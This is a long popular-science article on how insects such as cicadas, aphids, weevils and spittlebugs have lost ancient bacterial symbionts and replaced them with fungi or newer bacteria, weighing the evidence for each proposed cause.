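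The closest known relative of this fungus is *O. longissima*, which kills cicadas. The other species of *Meimuna* in the survey have symbionts from a different part of the fungal tree. Most likely, a newer fungal symbiont replaced an older one in an ancestor of *M. opalifera*. Like the strains of *Sodalis* that grow in laboratory dishes, the new fungus seems not to have lived in insects long enough to lose the ability to grow outside them. No one knows whether it also lives in the soil.

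Because the fungus grows in culture, Matsuura and colleagues could collect enough clean DNA to sequence its genome. The genome has 25.1 million base pairs and about 7,000 protein-coding genes, whereas *Hodgkinia* has fewer than 200 genes in all. The fungus has pathways for making histidine and methionine, as well as the other amino acids and a range of B vitamins, and it can recycle nitrogen from waste. These genes show what the fungus can make, but not how much of it reaches the cicada.

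Cobalamin is harder to account for, because only bacteria and archaea, another group of single-celled microbes, are known to make it. A cicada that lost *Hodgkinia* presumably lost the cobalamin it supplied, and must get it elsewhere or manage without it. The fungus may therefore not have taken over all of *Hodgkinia*'s functions.

The fungus has pathways that duplicate *Sulcia*'s functions, yet *M. opalifera* has kept *Sulcia*. *Fungal and bacterial endosymbionts of eared leafhoppers* describes two leafhoppers that have lost *Sulcia* and whose only symbionts are relatives of *Ophiocordyceps*. Huang and colleagues think that a cicada without *Sulcia* could still be found.

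### From parasite to partner

Matsuura and colleagues propose how a fungus that kills cicadas could evolve into one that supplies them with nutrients. The process would begin in the soil, where cicada nymphs are exposed to fungi for years. More than 30 of the roughly 240 species of *Ophiocordyceps* and related fungi known from Japan attack cicadas.

Once such a fungus has entered an insect, it first multiplies in the blood as separate, yeast-like cells called hyphal bodies, rather than as the threads typical of most fungi. It later kills its host and grows a fruiting body that releases spores. The hyphal bodies look like the symbionts and live in similar places. A mutation that weakened the fungus might leave it at this early stage, as a lasting infection that the cicada survives. Matsuura and colleagues therefore suggest that the symbionts are hyphal bodies that never go on to kill their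 host.

A harmless infection would still end when the cicada died, unless the fungus could get into the eggs. Matsuura and colleagues see entering the eggs as a substantial obstacle, and they do not know how the fungi overcame it. Once the fungus could pass through the eggs, an infected cicada might have an advantage over others, especially if its *Hodgkinia* was functioning poorly, because the fungus could supply the missing nutrients. The fungus might also protect the insect from other infections.

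The fungal tree is good evidence that the symbionts descend from parasites, but the steps between parasite and symbiont are hypothetical. A testable prediction is that some of these fungi still live as both. They would pass harmlessly through the eggs of breeding females but kill males, or females that have finished laying, and spread from the bodies as spores. Males cannot pass on a symbiont that travels only in eggs, so the fungus would lose nothing by killing them.

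This route does not seem to be unique to cicadas. The yeast-like symbionts that Siehl and colleagues found in tropical planthoppers are also related to *Ophiocordyceps*. Matsuura and colleagues cite a 1949 microscope survey that found fungal symbionts in 237 of 370 species (64%) of cicadas and related insects. Researchers have since sequenced DNA from only some of those fungi, so it is unclear how many evolved from insect-killing fungi.

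### Where the fungi live

Since the Japanese survey, much of the new evidence has come from Cong Wei's group at Northwest A&F University. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) reported in *Structural diversity of symbionts and related cellular mechanisms underlying vertical symbiont transmission* that most of the species they examined had fungi instead of *Hodgkinia*. The group has also traced the fungi's path through the insect's body.

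A cicada's bacteriomes look like bunches of grapes. In species with both bacteria, *Sulcia* lives around the edge of each grape and *Hodgkinia* in the centre. A fungus that replaced *Hodgkinia* lives elsewhere. In most adults with a fungus, it lives outside the bacteriomes, in the fat body, a tissue that stores and processes nutrients. In a few species it also lives in the sheath, the layer of cells that wraps each grape. *Symbionts in Hodgkinia-free cicadas and their implications for co-evolution* (2023) examined two related tribes of cicadas more closely, after earlier work had found fungi in the sheath in both. In a university news report on that study, *The Insect Systematics and Diversity Team has Made new Progress*, Luo (2023) says the arrangement is common in both tribes.

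In the cicadas with fungi, the part of the bacteriome that once housed *Hodgkinia* has disappeared. Matsuura and colleagues could no longer distinguish the organ's edge from its centre, and *Sulcia* filled the whole interior. The feather lice of pigeons and doves are different, since their successive symbionts seem to have used the same kind of cell. A newcomer can evidently take over a symbiont's function while living elsewhere in the body.

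Huang and colleagues compared eggs, newly hatched nymphs and adults in two species with fungi. In both species, the fungus was mixed with *Sulcia* in the egg and was in the bacteriome sheath when the nymph hatched. In adults, it was in the fat body in one species and in both the fat body and the sheath in the other. The group had earlier suggested that the fat body was a poor habitat and that the fungi were evolving towards life in the bacteriomes. They now suspect that the fungi are evolving towards life in the fat body, because the fungus moves there from the sheath as the insect grows. This is weak evidence about evolution, since the order in which the fungus occupies tissues during an insect's life need not match the order in which it came to occupy them over evolutionary time.

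Huang and colleagues also counted symbionts in slices of mature eggs. In four species with a fungus, there were about 4 to 24 *Sulcia* cells for every fungal cell. In two species with *Hodgkinia*, there were 9.5 and 13 *Hodgkinia* cells for every *Sulcia* cell. The researchers suspect that *Hodgkinia* has split in those two. A fungal cell carries its whole genome, so an egg should not need thousands of them to reliably get every gene. If so, the change to a fungus may also have freed some cicadas from having to supply their eggs with ever more *Hodgkinia*, although nobody has compared the total burden on the mother.

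### Seven losses and eighteen changes of fungus

As biologists have examined more cicadas, the minimum number of replacements has risen. Matsuura and colleagues inferred three changes from *Hodgkinia* to a fungus and three from one fungus to another. Luo's figures for the 2023 study are at least six of the first kind and seven of the second. *Dataset for co-phylogenetic analysis of Cicadas and their symbionts* (2025) raises the totals to at least seven losses of *Hodgkinia* and 18 replacements of one fungus by another.

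These figures assume that the ancestors of the cicadas with fungi once had *Hodgkinia*. *Hodgkinia* genomes differ so much between cicadas that several lineages might have acquired the bacterium separately, in which case some of the cicadas without it might never have had it. The 2025 analysis compared the evolutionary trees of cicadas and *Hodgkinia* and concluded that the bacterium infected the common ancestor of all cicadas and then diversified along with them.

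The larger number of fungal changes does not by itself mean that fungi are less reliable partners, because a lineage can lose *Hodgkinia* only once but can change fungi any number of times. But *Sulcia* could also have been lost, and no known cicada has lost it. That partnership has lasted for hundreds of millions of years in the same insects that have changed fungi repeatedly. *A Study on Symbiotic Systems of Cicadas Provides New Insights* likewise found that the *Sulcia* tree generally matches the cicada tree, while the fungal tree mostly does not.

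Luo and the 2025 dataset both link the many replacements to the cicadas' long life underground, which gives soil fungi many chances to infect them. This could explain why cicadas have had so many candidate replacements, but not why some lineages switched and others kept *Hodgkinia*, since the nymphs of both live underground.

### Did *Hodgkinia* and a fungus ever share a cicada?

A cicada that lost *Hodgkinia* before it had a fungus would have had no obvious source of histidine and methionine, so it seems likely that the fungus arrived first and the two lived together for a time. Matsuura and colleagues found no cicada with both among their 219, but members of a species usually have the same obligate symbionts, so the survey amounts to only 24 observations. If one cicada species in ten had both symbionts, and each species were an independent draw, the chance of finding none among 24 would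 be 0.9^24, or about 8%. If one in twenty did, the chance would be about 29%. The survey suggests that overlap is uncommon at any one time, as one would expect if each replacement were quick compared with the life of a species.

The Chinese cicada *Subpsaltria yangi*, which has *Sulcia* in its bacteriomes and a fungus in its fat body, may also retain some *Hodgkinia*. Huang and colleagues note that an earlier study found a few *Hodgkinia* sequences in the bacteriomes, but they do not determine whether these came from a surviving remnant of *Hodgkinia* or from laboratory contamination.

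The summary of the 2025 dataset goes much further, reporting direct evidence that *Hodgkinia* moved inside the cells of *Sulcia* while a fungus was replacing it. This is plausible, because bacteria live inside other bacteria in mealybugs, and Huang and colleagues cite a leafhopper in which *Arsenophonus* lives inside *Sulcia*. But the file deposited with the dataset cannot confirm the claim. It contains the cicadas' own genes, which biologists can use to build the insects' family tree. Showing where *Hodgkinia* lives would require microscope images in which separate probes mark *Hodgkinia*, *Sulcia* and the fungus, preferably from several insects.

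The summary describes *Hodgkinia* as moving in "to seek refuge", but a picture of one bacterium inside another could not show that. Campbell and colleagues point out that even the largest *Hodgkinia* genome lacks the genes for making its own membranes, so it is hard to see how the bacterium could force its way into another cell. *Sulcia* might instead have enclosed stray *Hodgkinia* cells when the separate compartment in the centre of the bacteriome broke down. The position of *Hodgkinia* also would not show whether it was still useful. Biologists would have to check whether its genes for making histidine and methionine were intact and active.

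The evidence for overlap does not depend on any of this. If an adult cicada has both living *Hodgkinia* and an established fungus, the two have coexisted, wherever in the body *Hodgkinia* is. The cicada's mother must also have had *Hodgkinia*, because it is inherited only from the mother. Such a cicada would show that a fungus can become established before *Hodgkinia* is lost, but not whether the fungus drove *Hodgkinia* out or replaced a bacterium that was already failing.

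## What happened in aphids and weevils?

When a fungus replaced *Hodgkinia* in cicadas, *Sulcia* kept making most of the essential amino acids. Most aphids depend on *Buchnera* alone, so a lineage that loses it has to get everything *Buchnera* made from somewhere else. Biologists know of two aphid lineages that have done this. In many more, a second bacterium has joined *Buchnera* without replacing it. Weevils have changed symbionts too, but the bacterium they lost, *Nardonella*, seems to have mattered less to them than *Buchnera* does to aphids.

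### A fungus in place of *Buchnera*

In 1992 Fukatsu and Ishikawa described an aphid that carried a yeast-like fungus. The aphid belongs to a group within the Cerataphidini, an Asian tribe (a set of related genera). All aphids in this group have such a fungus and no *Buchnera*. Vogel and Moran (2013), in *Functional and Evolutionary Analysis of the Genome of an Obligate Fungal Symbiont*, sequenced the fungus from one member, *Cerataphis brasiliensis*, collected from palms in Florida. They crushed the aphids with glass beads, destroyed the loose aphid DNA with an enzyme and then broke open the tough-walled fungal cells. Some aphid DNA remained, but it was easy to tell apart from the fungal DNA because G and C made up only about 22% of its letters, compared with 56% in the fungus.

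The fungal genome has about 25.4 million base pairs, roughly 40 times as many as the *Buchnera* genome in the pea aphid, and nearly 7,000 genes. It is almost exactly the same size as the fungal genome that Matsuura and colleagues sequenced from a cicada. The aphid fungus has the genes to make all the amino acids found in proteins, including the non-essential ones, most of which *Buchnera* has to get from the aphid. It can also convert nitrate to ammonia and use the ammonia to make amino acids.

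The fungus in *Cerataphis* may also recycle waste, because it has an intact gene for uricase, an enzyme that breaks down uric acid, freeing its nitrogen. But most aphids excrete ammonia rather than uric acid, and when Vogel and Moran wrote, nobody had checked whether *Cerataphis* contains any uric acid. The fungi of two related aphid genera have only broken copies of the gene, so those aphids evidently live without this recycling.

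Mothers pass the fungus to their young, as they do with *Buchnera*. The fungus has taken over *Buchnera*'s function but, as in cicadas, not its old bacteriocytes. It lives partly inside other cells and partly between them. Its ancestry also resembles that of the cicada symbionts, since its closest relatives with sequenced genomes are fungi that kill insects. In the aphid symbiont, 20 families of genes linked to causing disease have shrunk, but it still has at least ten genes for polyketide synthases, enzymes that related fungi use to make toxins and antibiotics. Vogel and Moran suggest that these might protect the aphids, which live in long-lasting tropical colonies that predators and parasites can easily find, but nobody has tested this.

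The fungus shows some of the same decay as *Buchnera*. Its proteins have changed about 2.5 times as fast as those of *Metarhizium anisopliae*, a free-living insect killer, but only about 1.4 times as fast as those of another, *Cordyceps militaris*. The likely cause is the same bottleneck in transmission from mother to offspring. Unlike *Buchnera*, the fungus has kept the genes for sexual reproduction, which could slow Muller's ratchet. No one has seen it reproduce sexually, but many fungi disable repeated stretches of DNA by mutating them during the sexual cycle, and the repeats in the aphid fungus carry the typical mutations. Most of those repeats are old, however, so the mutations may date from before the fungus was confined to aphids.

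Fossils of the aphids' host plants suggest that this group of aphids arose between 99 and 65 million years ago. Since only some of its members have the fungus, the fungus cannot have replaced *Buchnera* before the group arose, and Vogel and Moran think the replacement may have happened as recently as 35 million years ago. They estimate that the partnership with *Buchnera* began at least 200 million years ago. If so, aphids had carried *Buchnera* for at least 100 million years before the fungus replaced it.

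Other Cerataphidini do have *Buchnera*, although Gil and Latorre describe the whole tribe as lacking it. A preprint, *Evolution of multi-partner symbiotic systems in the Cerataphidini tribe* (2025), reports species that have *Buchnera* together with a second bacterium, while species from two related tribes have only *Buchnera*. In the two Cerataphidini whose symbionts were sequenced for the preprint, *Buchnera* has about 400,000 letters of DNA, compared with about 600,000 in aphids that have no second symbiont. The second bacterium has the full pathway for making the vitamin riboflavin, which *Buchnera* has lost.

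According to the preprint, *Buchnera*'s genome probably shrank, and the first companion bacterium arrived, in the common ancestor of the tribe. If the aphids with fungi descend from that ancestor, as their place in the tribe suggests, the fungus replaced a *Buchnera* whose genome was already badly eroded, and probably a second bacterium as well.

### A bacterium in place of *Buchnera*

The other full replacement is in the aphid genus *Geopemphigus*. Chong and Moran (2018), in *Evolutionary loss and replacement of Buchnera, the obligate endosymbiont of aphids*, found that these aphids have no *Buchnera* and instead carry *Skilesia alterna*, a bacterium that passes from mother to offspring. It belongs to the Bacteroidetes, a large group that is only distantly related to *Buchnera* and includes *Sulcia* and several other known insect symbionts.

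Its genome has 1.32 million letters, about twice as many as that of *Buchnera* in the pea aphid. The genome's record at the University of California, Santa Cruz, lists 1,332 genes. Chong and Moran found that the bacterium had lost many of its ancestors' genes, leaving its genome smaller than those of free-living Bacteroidetes but larger than those of long-established symbionts. Like *Buchnera*, it has kept pathways for making amino acids and vitamins. Gil and Latorre interpret the genome's size and its low share of G and C (37%) as signs that it is eroding.

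*Geopemphigus* probably did not start out with an especially eroded *Buchnera*. It belongs to the tribe Fordini, and Manzano-Marín, Coeur d'acier and colleagues (2023), in *Co-obligate symbioses have repeatedly evolved across aphids*, found that *Buchnera* in other Fordini has one of the larger genomes for that symbiont, with at least 580,000 letters. They also looked for relatives of *Skilesia* in three other genera of the tribe and found none. *Buchnera* could have decayed in the *Geopemphigus* lineage after it split from the others, and living insects can't be used to check this. But judging by their relatives, the two lineages that lost *Buchnera* started out with *Buchnera* genomes that were eroded to quite different degrees.

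### Second partners beside *Buchnera*

The aphid family has about 5,200 species, but Gil and Latorre knew of only these two replacements in 2019, and Manzano-Marín and colleagues listed the same two in 2023. Aphids much more often add a second symbiont and keep *Buchnera*. Manzano-Marín and colleagues studied these additions by sequencing symbionts from 25 aphid species, re-examining existing sequences from 20 more, and searching 147 species for bacteria using the 16S gene. For each *Buchnera*, they listed the missing genes for making essential amino acids and B vitamins, then checked whether another bacterium in the same aphid had them. They found that such co-obligate partnerships have arisen at least six separate times and may exist in at least 11.4% of aphid species. Kucuk and colleagues also give six as the minimum number of origins.

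The second bacterium rarely supplies amino acids, because *Buchnera* has kept nearly all its genes for making them. The nutrient *Buchnera* can no longer make on its own is most often riboflavin, followed by biotin (vitamin B7). In *Anoecia* aphids, the two bacteria make biotin together. A relative of the facultative symbiont *Fukatsuia* has two of the genes for the last steps, and *Buchnera* has the third. Exceptions include *Periphyllus*, a genus found on maples, in which *Serratia symbiotica* has taken over the production of histidine and tryptophan.

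Such conclusions rest on gene sequences, and a gene that looks broken may still work. Earlier researchers concluded that *Buchnera* in *Periphyllus* could no longer make phenylalanine, because a run of As disrupts one of the necessary genes. Manzano-Marín and colleagues found the same run in every *Buchnera* sequenced from that aphid subfamily. Experiments on other *Buchnera* strains have shown that the cell's machinery sometimes slips on such a run and produces a working protein anyway. Manzano-Marín and colleagues therefore count the gene as functional.

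In a few aphids, *Buchnera* has lost the ability to make a nutrient, and no known partner makes it instead. *Buchnera* lacks a gene for making arginine in the walnut aphid and the genes for making histidine in the sycamore aphid, and it cannot make biotin in two gall-making species. Manzano-Marín and colleagues suggest that these aphids may have richer food, or may use genes that their ancestors acquired from other bacteria, as mealybugs and whiteflies do. An undetected symbiont is also possible. They found traces of *Fukatsuia* in the sycamore aphid, but known *Fukatsuia* strains also lack the genes for making histidine, and microscope studies have shown only two kinds of bacteria in that aphid. If food or the insect's own genes supply the missing nutrient, some aphids have stopped needing a microbe for that nutrient while still needing microbes for others.

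### Gene loss without a new partner

Manzano-Marín and colleagues tested whether aphids need a second partner whenever *Buchnera*'s genome becomes small enough. They built a family tree of 48 *Buchnera* strains from 229 shared proteins. The common ancestor had genes for at least 653 proteins, and the team worked out how many genes each branch had lost. Large losses and new partners often occurred on different branches.

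In two related aphid subfamilies, the Calaphidinae and Phyllaphidinae, *Buchnera* generally has fewer than 450,000 letters of DNA, about as few as in the cedar aphid and its relatives. Yet most of these aphids have no second obligate partner, because their *Buchnera* kept the genes that the insect relies on. The walnut aphid, a member of the Calaphidinae, does need one. On the branch leading to it, *Buchnera* lost only 18 genes, but eight of them were for making essential amino acids or B vitamins.

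Even genome length can be misleading. In two other aphids, *Buchnera* has long genomes but only about 450 genes, because more than a quarter of the DNA no longer has any recognisable trace of a gene. The genes decayed first, and deletions have not yet removed the leftover DNA.

| Aphids | Letters of DNA in *Buchnera* | Second obligate partner | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pea aphid | 610,000 | None | Gil and Latorre |
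| Species from the Hormaphidini and Nipponaphidini | 630,000 and 580,000, with about 450 genes each | None | Manzano-Marín and colleagues |
| Most Calaphidinae and Phyllaphidinae | Generally under 450,000 | None | Manzano-Marín and colleagues |
| Cedar aphid | 402,000 | *Serratia symbiotica* | Gil and Latorre |
| *Ceratovacuna nekoashi* | About 400,000 | *Arsenophonus* | *Evolution of multi-partner symbiotic systems* |
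| *Pseudoregma panicola* | About 400,000 | *Symbiopectobacterium* | *Evolution of multi-partner symbiotic systems* |

Some biologists have proposed that facultative symbionts cause *Buchnera*'s genome to decay. On this view, once an aphid carries a second bacterium that can make riboflavin, *Buchnera* can lose its own riboflavin genes without harming the aphid. Manzano-Marín and colleagues think instead that the genome decays anyway, and that the aphid comes to need a second bacterium when *Buchnera* happens to lose a vital gene. They cite the Aphidinae, the largest aphid subfamily, where 56% of their samples contained at least one facultative symbiont. *Buchnera* still has some of its largest genomes there, and they found no second obligate partner.

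This is good evidence that facultative symbionts do not speed up the erosion of *Buchnera* as a whole. It is weaker evidence about the order of events when a vital gene is lost. An aphid whose *Buchnera* had just stopped making riboflavin would have needed another source at once, so a bacterium that could supply it may well have been present already.

*Buchnera* is also slightly less isolated from other bacteria than usually thought. Manzano-Marín and colleagues found two strains that each have a different gene absent from all other *Buchnera*. Both genes are on plasmids, small rings of DNA separate from the main chromosome, and both probably came from other bacteria. The function of one is unknown, and neither restores a lost pathway. Gaining two genes over such a long history does little to offset the loss of hundreds.

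### Changing the second partner

The second partners change far more often than *Buchnera* does. The best-studied examples are in the Lachninae, the subfamily that includes the cedar aphid. The subfamily's ancestor seems to have acquired *Serratia symbiotica* after *Buchnera* lost the riboflavin pathway. Gil and Latorre count at least six later replacements of the second partner across the subfamily, by bacteria including *Fukatsuia*, *Sodalis* and a relative of *Erwinia*.

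*Cinara*, the largest genus in the subfamily, has had many symbiont replacements. In eight cases one *Serratia* replaced another, which a survey that identified bacteria only by genus would have missed. Meseguer, Manzano-Marín and colleagues (2017), in *Buchnera has changed flatmate*, found no link between these replacements and the aphids' ecological expansions. They suggest that replacement occurred because the older partner's genome had deteriorated or because bacteria with similar abilities competed. The need for riboflavin presumably continued throughout, since *Buchnera* could not recover the pathway for making it.

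A function can persist after the bacterium that brought it is lost, if another symbiont acquires the genes. One group of *Cinara* aphids now depends on *Erwinia haradaeae*, whose genes for making biotin and thiamin (vitamin B1) probably came from a *Sodalis*-like bacterium that once lived in the same insects. In at least one species, the thiamin genes have since passed from *Erwinia* to a third symbiont, *Hamiltonella*. Manzano-Marín and colleagues do not know how genes move between symbionts, but suspect that it happens when two kinds of bacteria infect the same cell.

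The Cerataphidini have also replaced their second symbionts. Two species of *Ceratovacuna* have *Arsenophonus* strains from different parts of the bacterial tree, and *Pseudoregma panicola* has *Symbiopectobacterium* instead. Aphids therefore resemble mealybugs and the cicadas' relatives, in which the oldest symbiont usually stays while others are gained and lost.

Most of the new partners belong to groups that also include facultative symbionts. The 16S survey found *Serratia symbiotica* in 77 of 223 aphid samples, more than three times as many as any other second symbiont, and *Serratia* has become obligate at least four separate times. It also kept pea aphids without *Buchnera* reproducing for 24 generations in the experiment by Koga and colleagues. But a bacterium does not have to be common to become obligate. *Sodalis*-like bacteria, which have become obligate in several aphid lineages,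 were found in only 15 samples, and relatives of *Skilesia* were found in just two.

### *Nardonella* and its successors in weevils

Weevils are beetles with more than 60,000 described species, many of which carry *Nardonella*, the oldest and most widespread known weevil symbiont. *Endosymbiont Phylogenesis in the Dryophthoridae Weevils* (Lefevre, Charles and colleagues, 2004) compared the 16S genes of symbionts from the weevil family that includes grain weevils and palm weevils. It examined 19 species from around the world, and all but one had bacteria in a bacteriome.

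The bacteria fell into three groups. *Nardonella*, the largest, was present in five of the nine genera studied. G and C made up only 40.5% of its 16S gene, and the gene had evolved quickly, which both suggest that it had lived inside insects for a long time. Its family tree also matched that of the weevils, which suggests a single infection. Lefevre and colleagues date that infection to about 100 million years ago. In the other two groups, G and C made up 53.4% and 53.8% of the gene, so these bacteria probably arrived much later. One of them is *Sodalis pierantonius*, the symbiont of the grain weevils (*Sitophilus*).

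The grain weevils' young symbiont is a replacement only if their ancestors had *Nardonella*, which they probably did. *Long-term evolutionary stability of bacterial endosymbiosis in curculionoidea* (2008) examined two species of *Hylobius*, which belong to a different branch of the weevils, and found bacteria that join the tree at the base of the *Nardonella* group. The trees of these weevils and their bacteria match closely, and the partnership is estimated to be about 125 million years old. It would then go back to an ancestor that *Hylobius* shares with the grain weevils, and the grain weevils would have lost *Nardonella* later.

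*Nardonella* has also disappeared from *Curculio*, a genus whose larvae often develop inside acorns and other nuts, and from related weevils. A bacterium called *Curculioniphilus* has replaced it. Toju and colleagues (2013) found *Curculioniphilus* in 27 of the 36 species they examined. If the ancestor of the group had it, the other nine have presumably lost it, unless the tests missed it.

### What *Sodalis* does for a grain weevil

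*Nardonella* makes tyrosine for the weevil's cuticle. *Sodalis*, which replaced it in grain weevils, supplies tyrosine too, so the new symbiont took over a known function of the old one. It also provides the vitamins and other amino acids missing from the weevils' present diet of grain.

Weevils need tyrosine most just after metamorphosis, when the new adult is still soft. *Endosymbiosis morphological reorganization during metamorphosis diverges in weevils* (Maire, Chouaia and colleagues, 2020) summarises what Vigneron and colleagues found in 2014. In the rice weevil, the *Sodalis* population grows enormously during the first week of adult life, while the insect builds its cuticle. When the cuticle is finished, the weevil rapidly breaks down the bacteria and the bacteriocytes and reuses the material. Females cannot destroy all their bacteria, because some have to enter the eggs.

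Differences in timing between species fit this explanation. The granary weevil, a flightless relative of the rice weevil, takes about 15 days to complete its cuticle, compared with seven for the rice weevil, and its bacteria increase and decline more gradually. Grain weevils therefore need their symbiont most while they are building their cuticle. An adult that has finished its cuticle can do without most of the bacteria it had a week earlier, whereas aphids deprived of *Buchnera* become sterile.

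### Two bacteriomes at metamorphosis

Beetles rebuild most of their bodies between larva and adult, and the bacteriome must still function afterwards. In rice weevil larvae, the bacteriome is a single organ around the front part of the gut. When metamorphosis begins, the organ breaks up and its bacteriocytes move along the midgut. They stop beside clusters of what seem to be stem cells, which can still develop into other cell types. Bacteria enter these cells, and sometimes their nuclei. New bacteriomes then form at the tips of small pouches along the gut, so the adult has many.

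Gene activity suggests that both partners take part. The weevil changes the activity of genes that help cells move and stick together. *Sodalis* seems to behave like an infection for a short time. It turns up its genes for a flagellum, the whip-like tail that bacteria swim with, and for a type III secretion system, a needle-like structure that many disease-causing bacteria use to inject proteins into host cells.

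Maire and colleagues then studied the red palm weevil, which belongs to the same family but still has *Nardonella*. They collected wild weevils from palms in Italy and marked the bacteria with fluorescent probes. In larvae, pupae and young adults, the bacteriome formed a collar around the gut and stayed in the same position, even though the gut changed shape. The bacteria were also present in developing eggs. The researchers examined only three insects at each stage, but the contrast with the rice weevil is clear.

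They suggest that the palm weevil can build its cuticle slowly and so does not need a rapidly growing population of bacteria. No one has measured how long its cuticle takes to form, but in two species of *Pachyrhynchus*, a genus of flightless weevils, it takes about 28 and 35 days, and at least one of them has *Nardonella*. The granary weevil's cuticle takes twice as long to form as the rice weevil's, yet its bacteriome goes through the same reorganisation. Speed alone therefore does not predict which weevils rearrange their bacteriomes, though the granary weevil could have inherited the process from a faster-growing ancestor.

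The age of the symbiont may also matter. *Nardonella* has lost the genes for the flagellum and the type III secretion system, so it may no longer be able to invade new cells as *Sodalis* does. The palm weevil's fixed bacteriome could then reflect the symbiont's limits as much as the insect's needs. Comparing the two weevils cannot separate these explanations, because the insects also differ in diet and habits. Examining *Curculio*, in which a different newcomer replaced *Nardonella*, would help.

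### How badly did the insects need the old symbiont?

The two aphid cases are the stronger evidence that an insect can replace a symbiont it needs. Every aphid that researchers have deprived of *Buchnera* without giving it another symbiont has grown poorly, failed to reproduce or both. But those experiments used the pea aphid and other members of the Aphidinae, whose *Buchnera* have relatively complete genomes. The ancestor of the aphids with fungi probably had *Buchnera* with a much reduced genome and may already have relied on a second bacterium for riboflavin. It must still have needed a symbiont to supply amino acids, but it may have depended on *Buchnera* for fewer things than a pea aphid does.

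The evidence for *Nardonella* is more limited and suggests a weaker dependence. Kuriwada, Hosokawa and colleagues (2010), in *Biological Role of Nardonella Endosymbiont in Its Weevil Host*, removed it from West Indian sweet potato weevils by feeding the larvae an artificial diet containing an antibiotic. The treated insects grew more slowly and weighed significantly less than untreated ones, which is a less severe harm than sterility. The harm may also differ between species, since a weevil that relies on a thick cuticle to survive drought or predators would suffer more from a shortage of tyrosine.

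Some red palm weevils may lack *Nardonella* in nature. *Spätzle Homolog-Mediated Toll-Like Pathway Regulates Innate Immune Responses* (2020) reports finding none in the populations it sampled, although Maire and colleagues clearly saw the bacterium in Italian populations. Failing to find the bacterium is weak evidence that it is absent, and *Host-Encoded Aminotransferase Import into the Endosymbiotic Bacteria Nardonella of Red Palm Weevil* (2024) reports that *Nardonella* takes in an enzyme made by the weevil, which suggests a close partnership. If some populations do live without *Nardonella*, the weevil's need for it must depend on local conditions.

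Grain weevils can live in the laboratory without any symbiont, and in 1983 Wicker compared the vitamin requirements of rice weevils with and without their bacteria. But the humidity experiment by Kanyile and colleagues suggests that *Sodalis* is close to essential in a dry grain store.

One relative, *Sitophilus linearis*, lives without a symbiont in the wild. It breeds in tamarind seeds rather than grain, and was the only species without bacteria in the survey by Lefevre and colleagues. Its ancestors almost certainly had *Nardonella*, and perhaps *Sodalis* after that, so this looks like a true symbiont loss. It would take feeding experiments to find out whether tamarind seeds supply what the bacteria once did or the weevil gets by with less.

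## Why would an insect lose a partner that has served it for so long?

An aphid without *Buchnera* leaves no descendants, so natural selection should favor keeping such a partner. Biologists have four main explanations for why insects sometimes lose one anyway. The old symbiont may deteriorate until a new one does better, or the insect's diet or habitat may change. A newcomer may simply be a better partner, or it may invade without helping the insect. These causes can act together, but each explanation predicts something different about the insects that switched.

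### Four explanations and their predictions

The usual explanation is that the symbiont's genome decays. Bennett and Moran argue that insects can rarely leave an obligate partnership, so they usually escape a failing symbiont by adding another or replacing it. Even the genes that survive erosion produce less efficient and less stable proteins. *Buchnera* compensates by constantly making large amounts of GroEL, which helps other proteins keep their shape. It makes as much in normal conditions as *E. coli* does under extreme heat, which uses energy and materials. If decay causes replacement, the old symbiont should have been functioning unusually badly just before the switch, and the new one should have restored the missing functions.

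A change in diet or habitat could make a symbiont unsuitable even if it works as well as ever. If so, replacements should fall on the same branches of the insects' family tree as changes in food or climate, and the new symbiont's genes should suit the new conditions. Bennett and Moran mention that the Typhlocybinae, a group of leafhoppers, may have lost their symbionts altogether when they switched from phloem sap to the contents of plant cells. Diet change and genome decay can also combine. The gall aphids whose *Buchnera* has lost nutrient genes would probably need a new symbiont to return to ordinary sap.

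A newcomer that helps the host more or burdens it less might also replace an old symbiont that still works. An old symbiont can become a greater burden without losing any useful genes. For example, a mutant bacterium that divides faster than the others will take up more of the places in each egg, even if the mother then lays fewer eggs. Lynch and colleagues analysed this conflict mathematically and found that it usually ends with the symbiont exploiting the host. The risk is greatest when each host cell contains many symbionts and when selection acts more strongly on the symbionts than on the hosts. Their theory covers a host with one symbiont, so it does not predict when a second would take over. If replacement happens because the newcomer is more beneficial or less of a burden, insects carrying both symbionts should have an old one with its useful genes intact, and the newcomer should increase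 the number of young.

An invader could instead spread because it is good at infecting insects, even if it helps them less than the old symbiont does. *Symbiotic Escherichia coli strains can better colonize host stinkbugs* (2026) shows that strains of *E. coli* that researchers had adapted to life in a stinkbug outcompeted the insect's natural symbionts but benefited the insect less. *Experimental Sodalis infection eliminates ancient insect symbiont* reports that a *Sodalis* introduced into a grain beetle eliminated the old symbiont while remaining harmful. If invasion is the cause, newly infected insects should do no better than uninfected ones, and the old symbiont should decline only after the invader arrives. The insects would also have to survive until the invader became useful, so this kind of replacement should happen mainly where the old symbiont was helpful but not vital.

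### The spittlebugs' new bacterium

Spittlebugs, like their relatives the cicadas, live on xylem sap. Their ancestral symbionts are *Sulcia* and *Zinderia*. Koga, Bennett and colleagues found in *Evolutionary replacement of obligate symbionts in an ancient and diverse insect lineage* (2013) that one tribe, the Philaenini, has kept *Sulcia* but replaced *Zinderia* with a relative of *Sodalis*.

*Functional convergence in reduced genomes of bacterial symbionts spanning 200 My* (2010) describes *Zinderia* from a spittlebug outside that tribe. Its genome has only about 208,000 letters of DNA, and just 13.5% of them are G or C, a sign of extreme erosion. It still makes three of the ten essential amino acids, including tryptophan, while *Sulcia* makes the other seven.

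Koga and Moran (2014), in *Swapping symbionts in spittlebugs*, sequenced the genome of the symbiont that replaced *Zinderia* in the meadow spittlebug, *Philaenus spumarius*. Mobile elements, pieces of DNA that copy themselves into new places, had disabled many of its genes, but it had kept the genes for making the amino acids that *Zinderia* once supplied. Mobile elements can land in any gene, so natural selection must have removed spittlebugs whose new symbiont could no longer make these amino acids. The insect evidently depends on the new symbiont for them now, but this does not show whether *Zinderia* was failing to make them when the new symbiont arrived.

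The new symbiont may also have brought an advantage that *Zinderia* lacked. It has a complete TCA cycle, a series of reactions that helps a cell get much more energy from its food. Xylem sap contains very little sugar, so a symbiont that uses fuel efficiently would leave more for the insect. Koga and Moran suggest that this could ease a severe energy shortage, but their evidence is a list of genes, not a measurement of the insect's energy use. Even if the benefit exists today, it may have played no part in the original switch.

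A change of diet is a less likely cause, because all spittlebugs drink xylem sap, including those with *Zinderia*. *Diversity and composition of the bacterial communities associated with the Australian spittlebugs* (2024) found *Zinderia* and *Sulcia* in two Australian species from the same family as the meadow spittlebug. An ancestor of the Philaenini could still have moved to plants with poorer sap, but it did not need a new symbiont just to feed on xylem.

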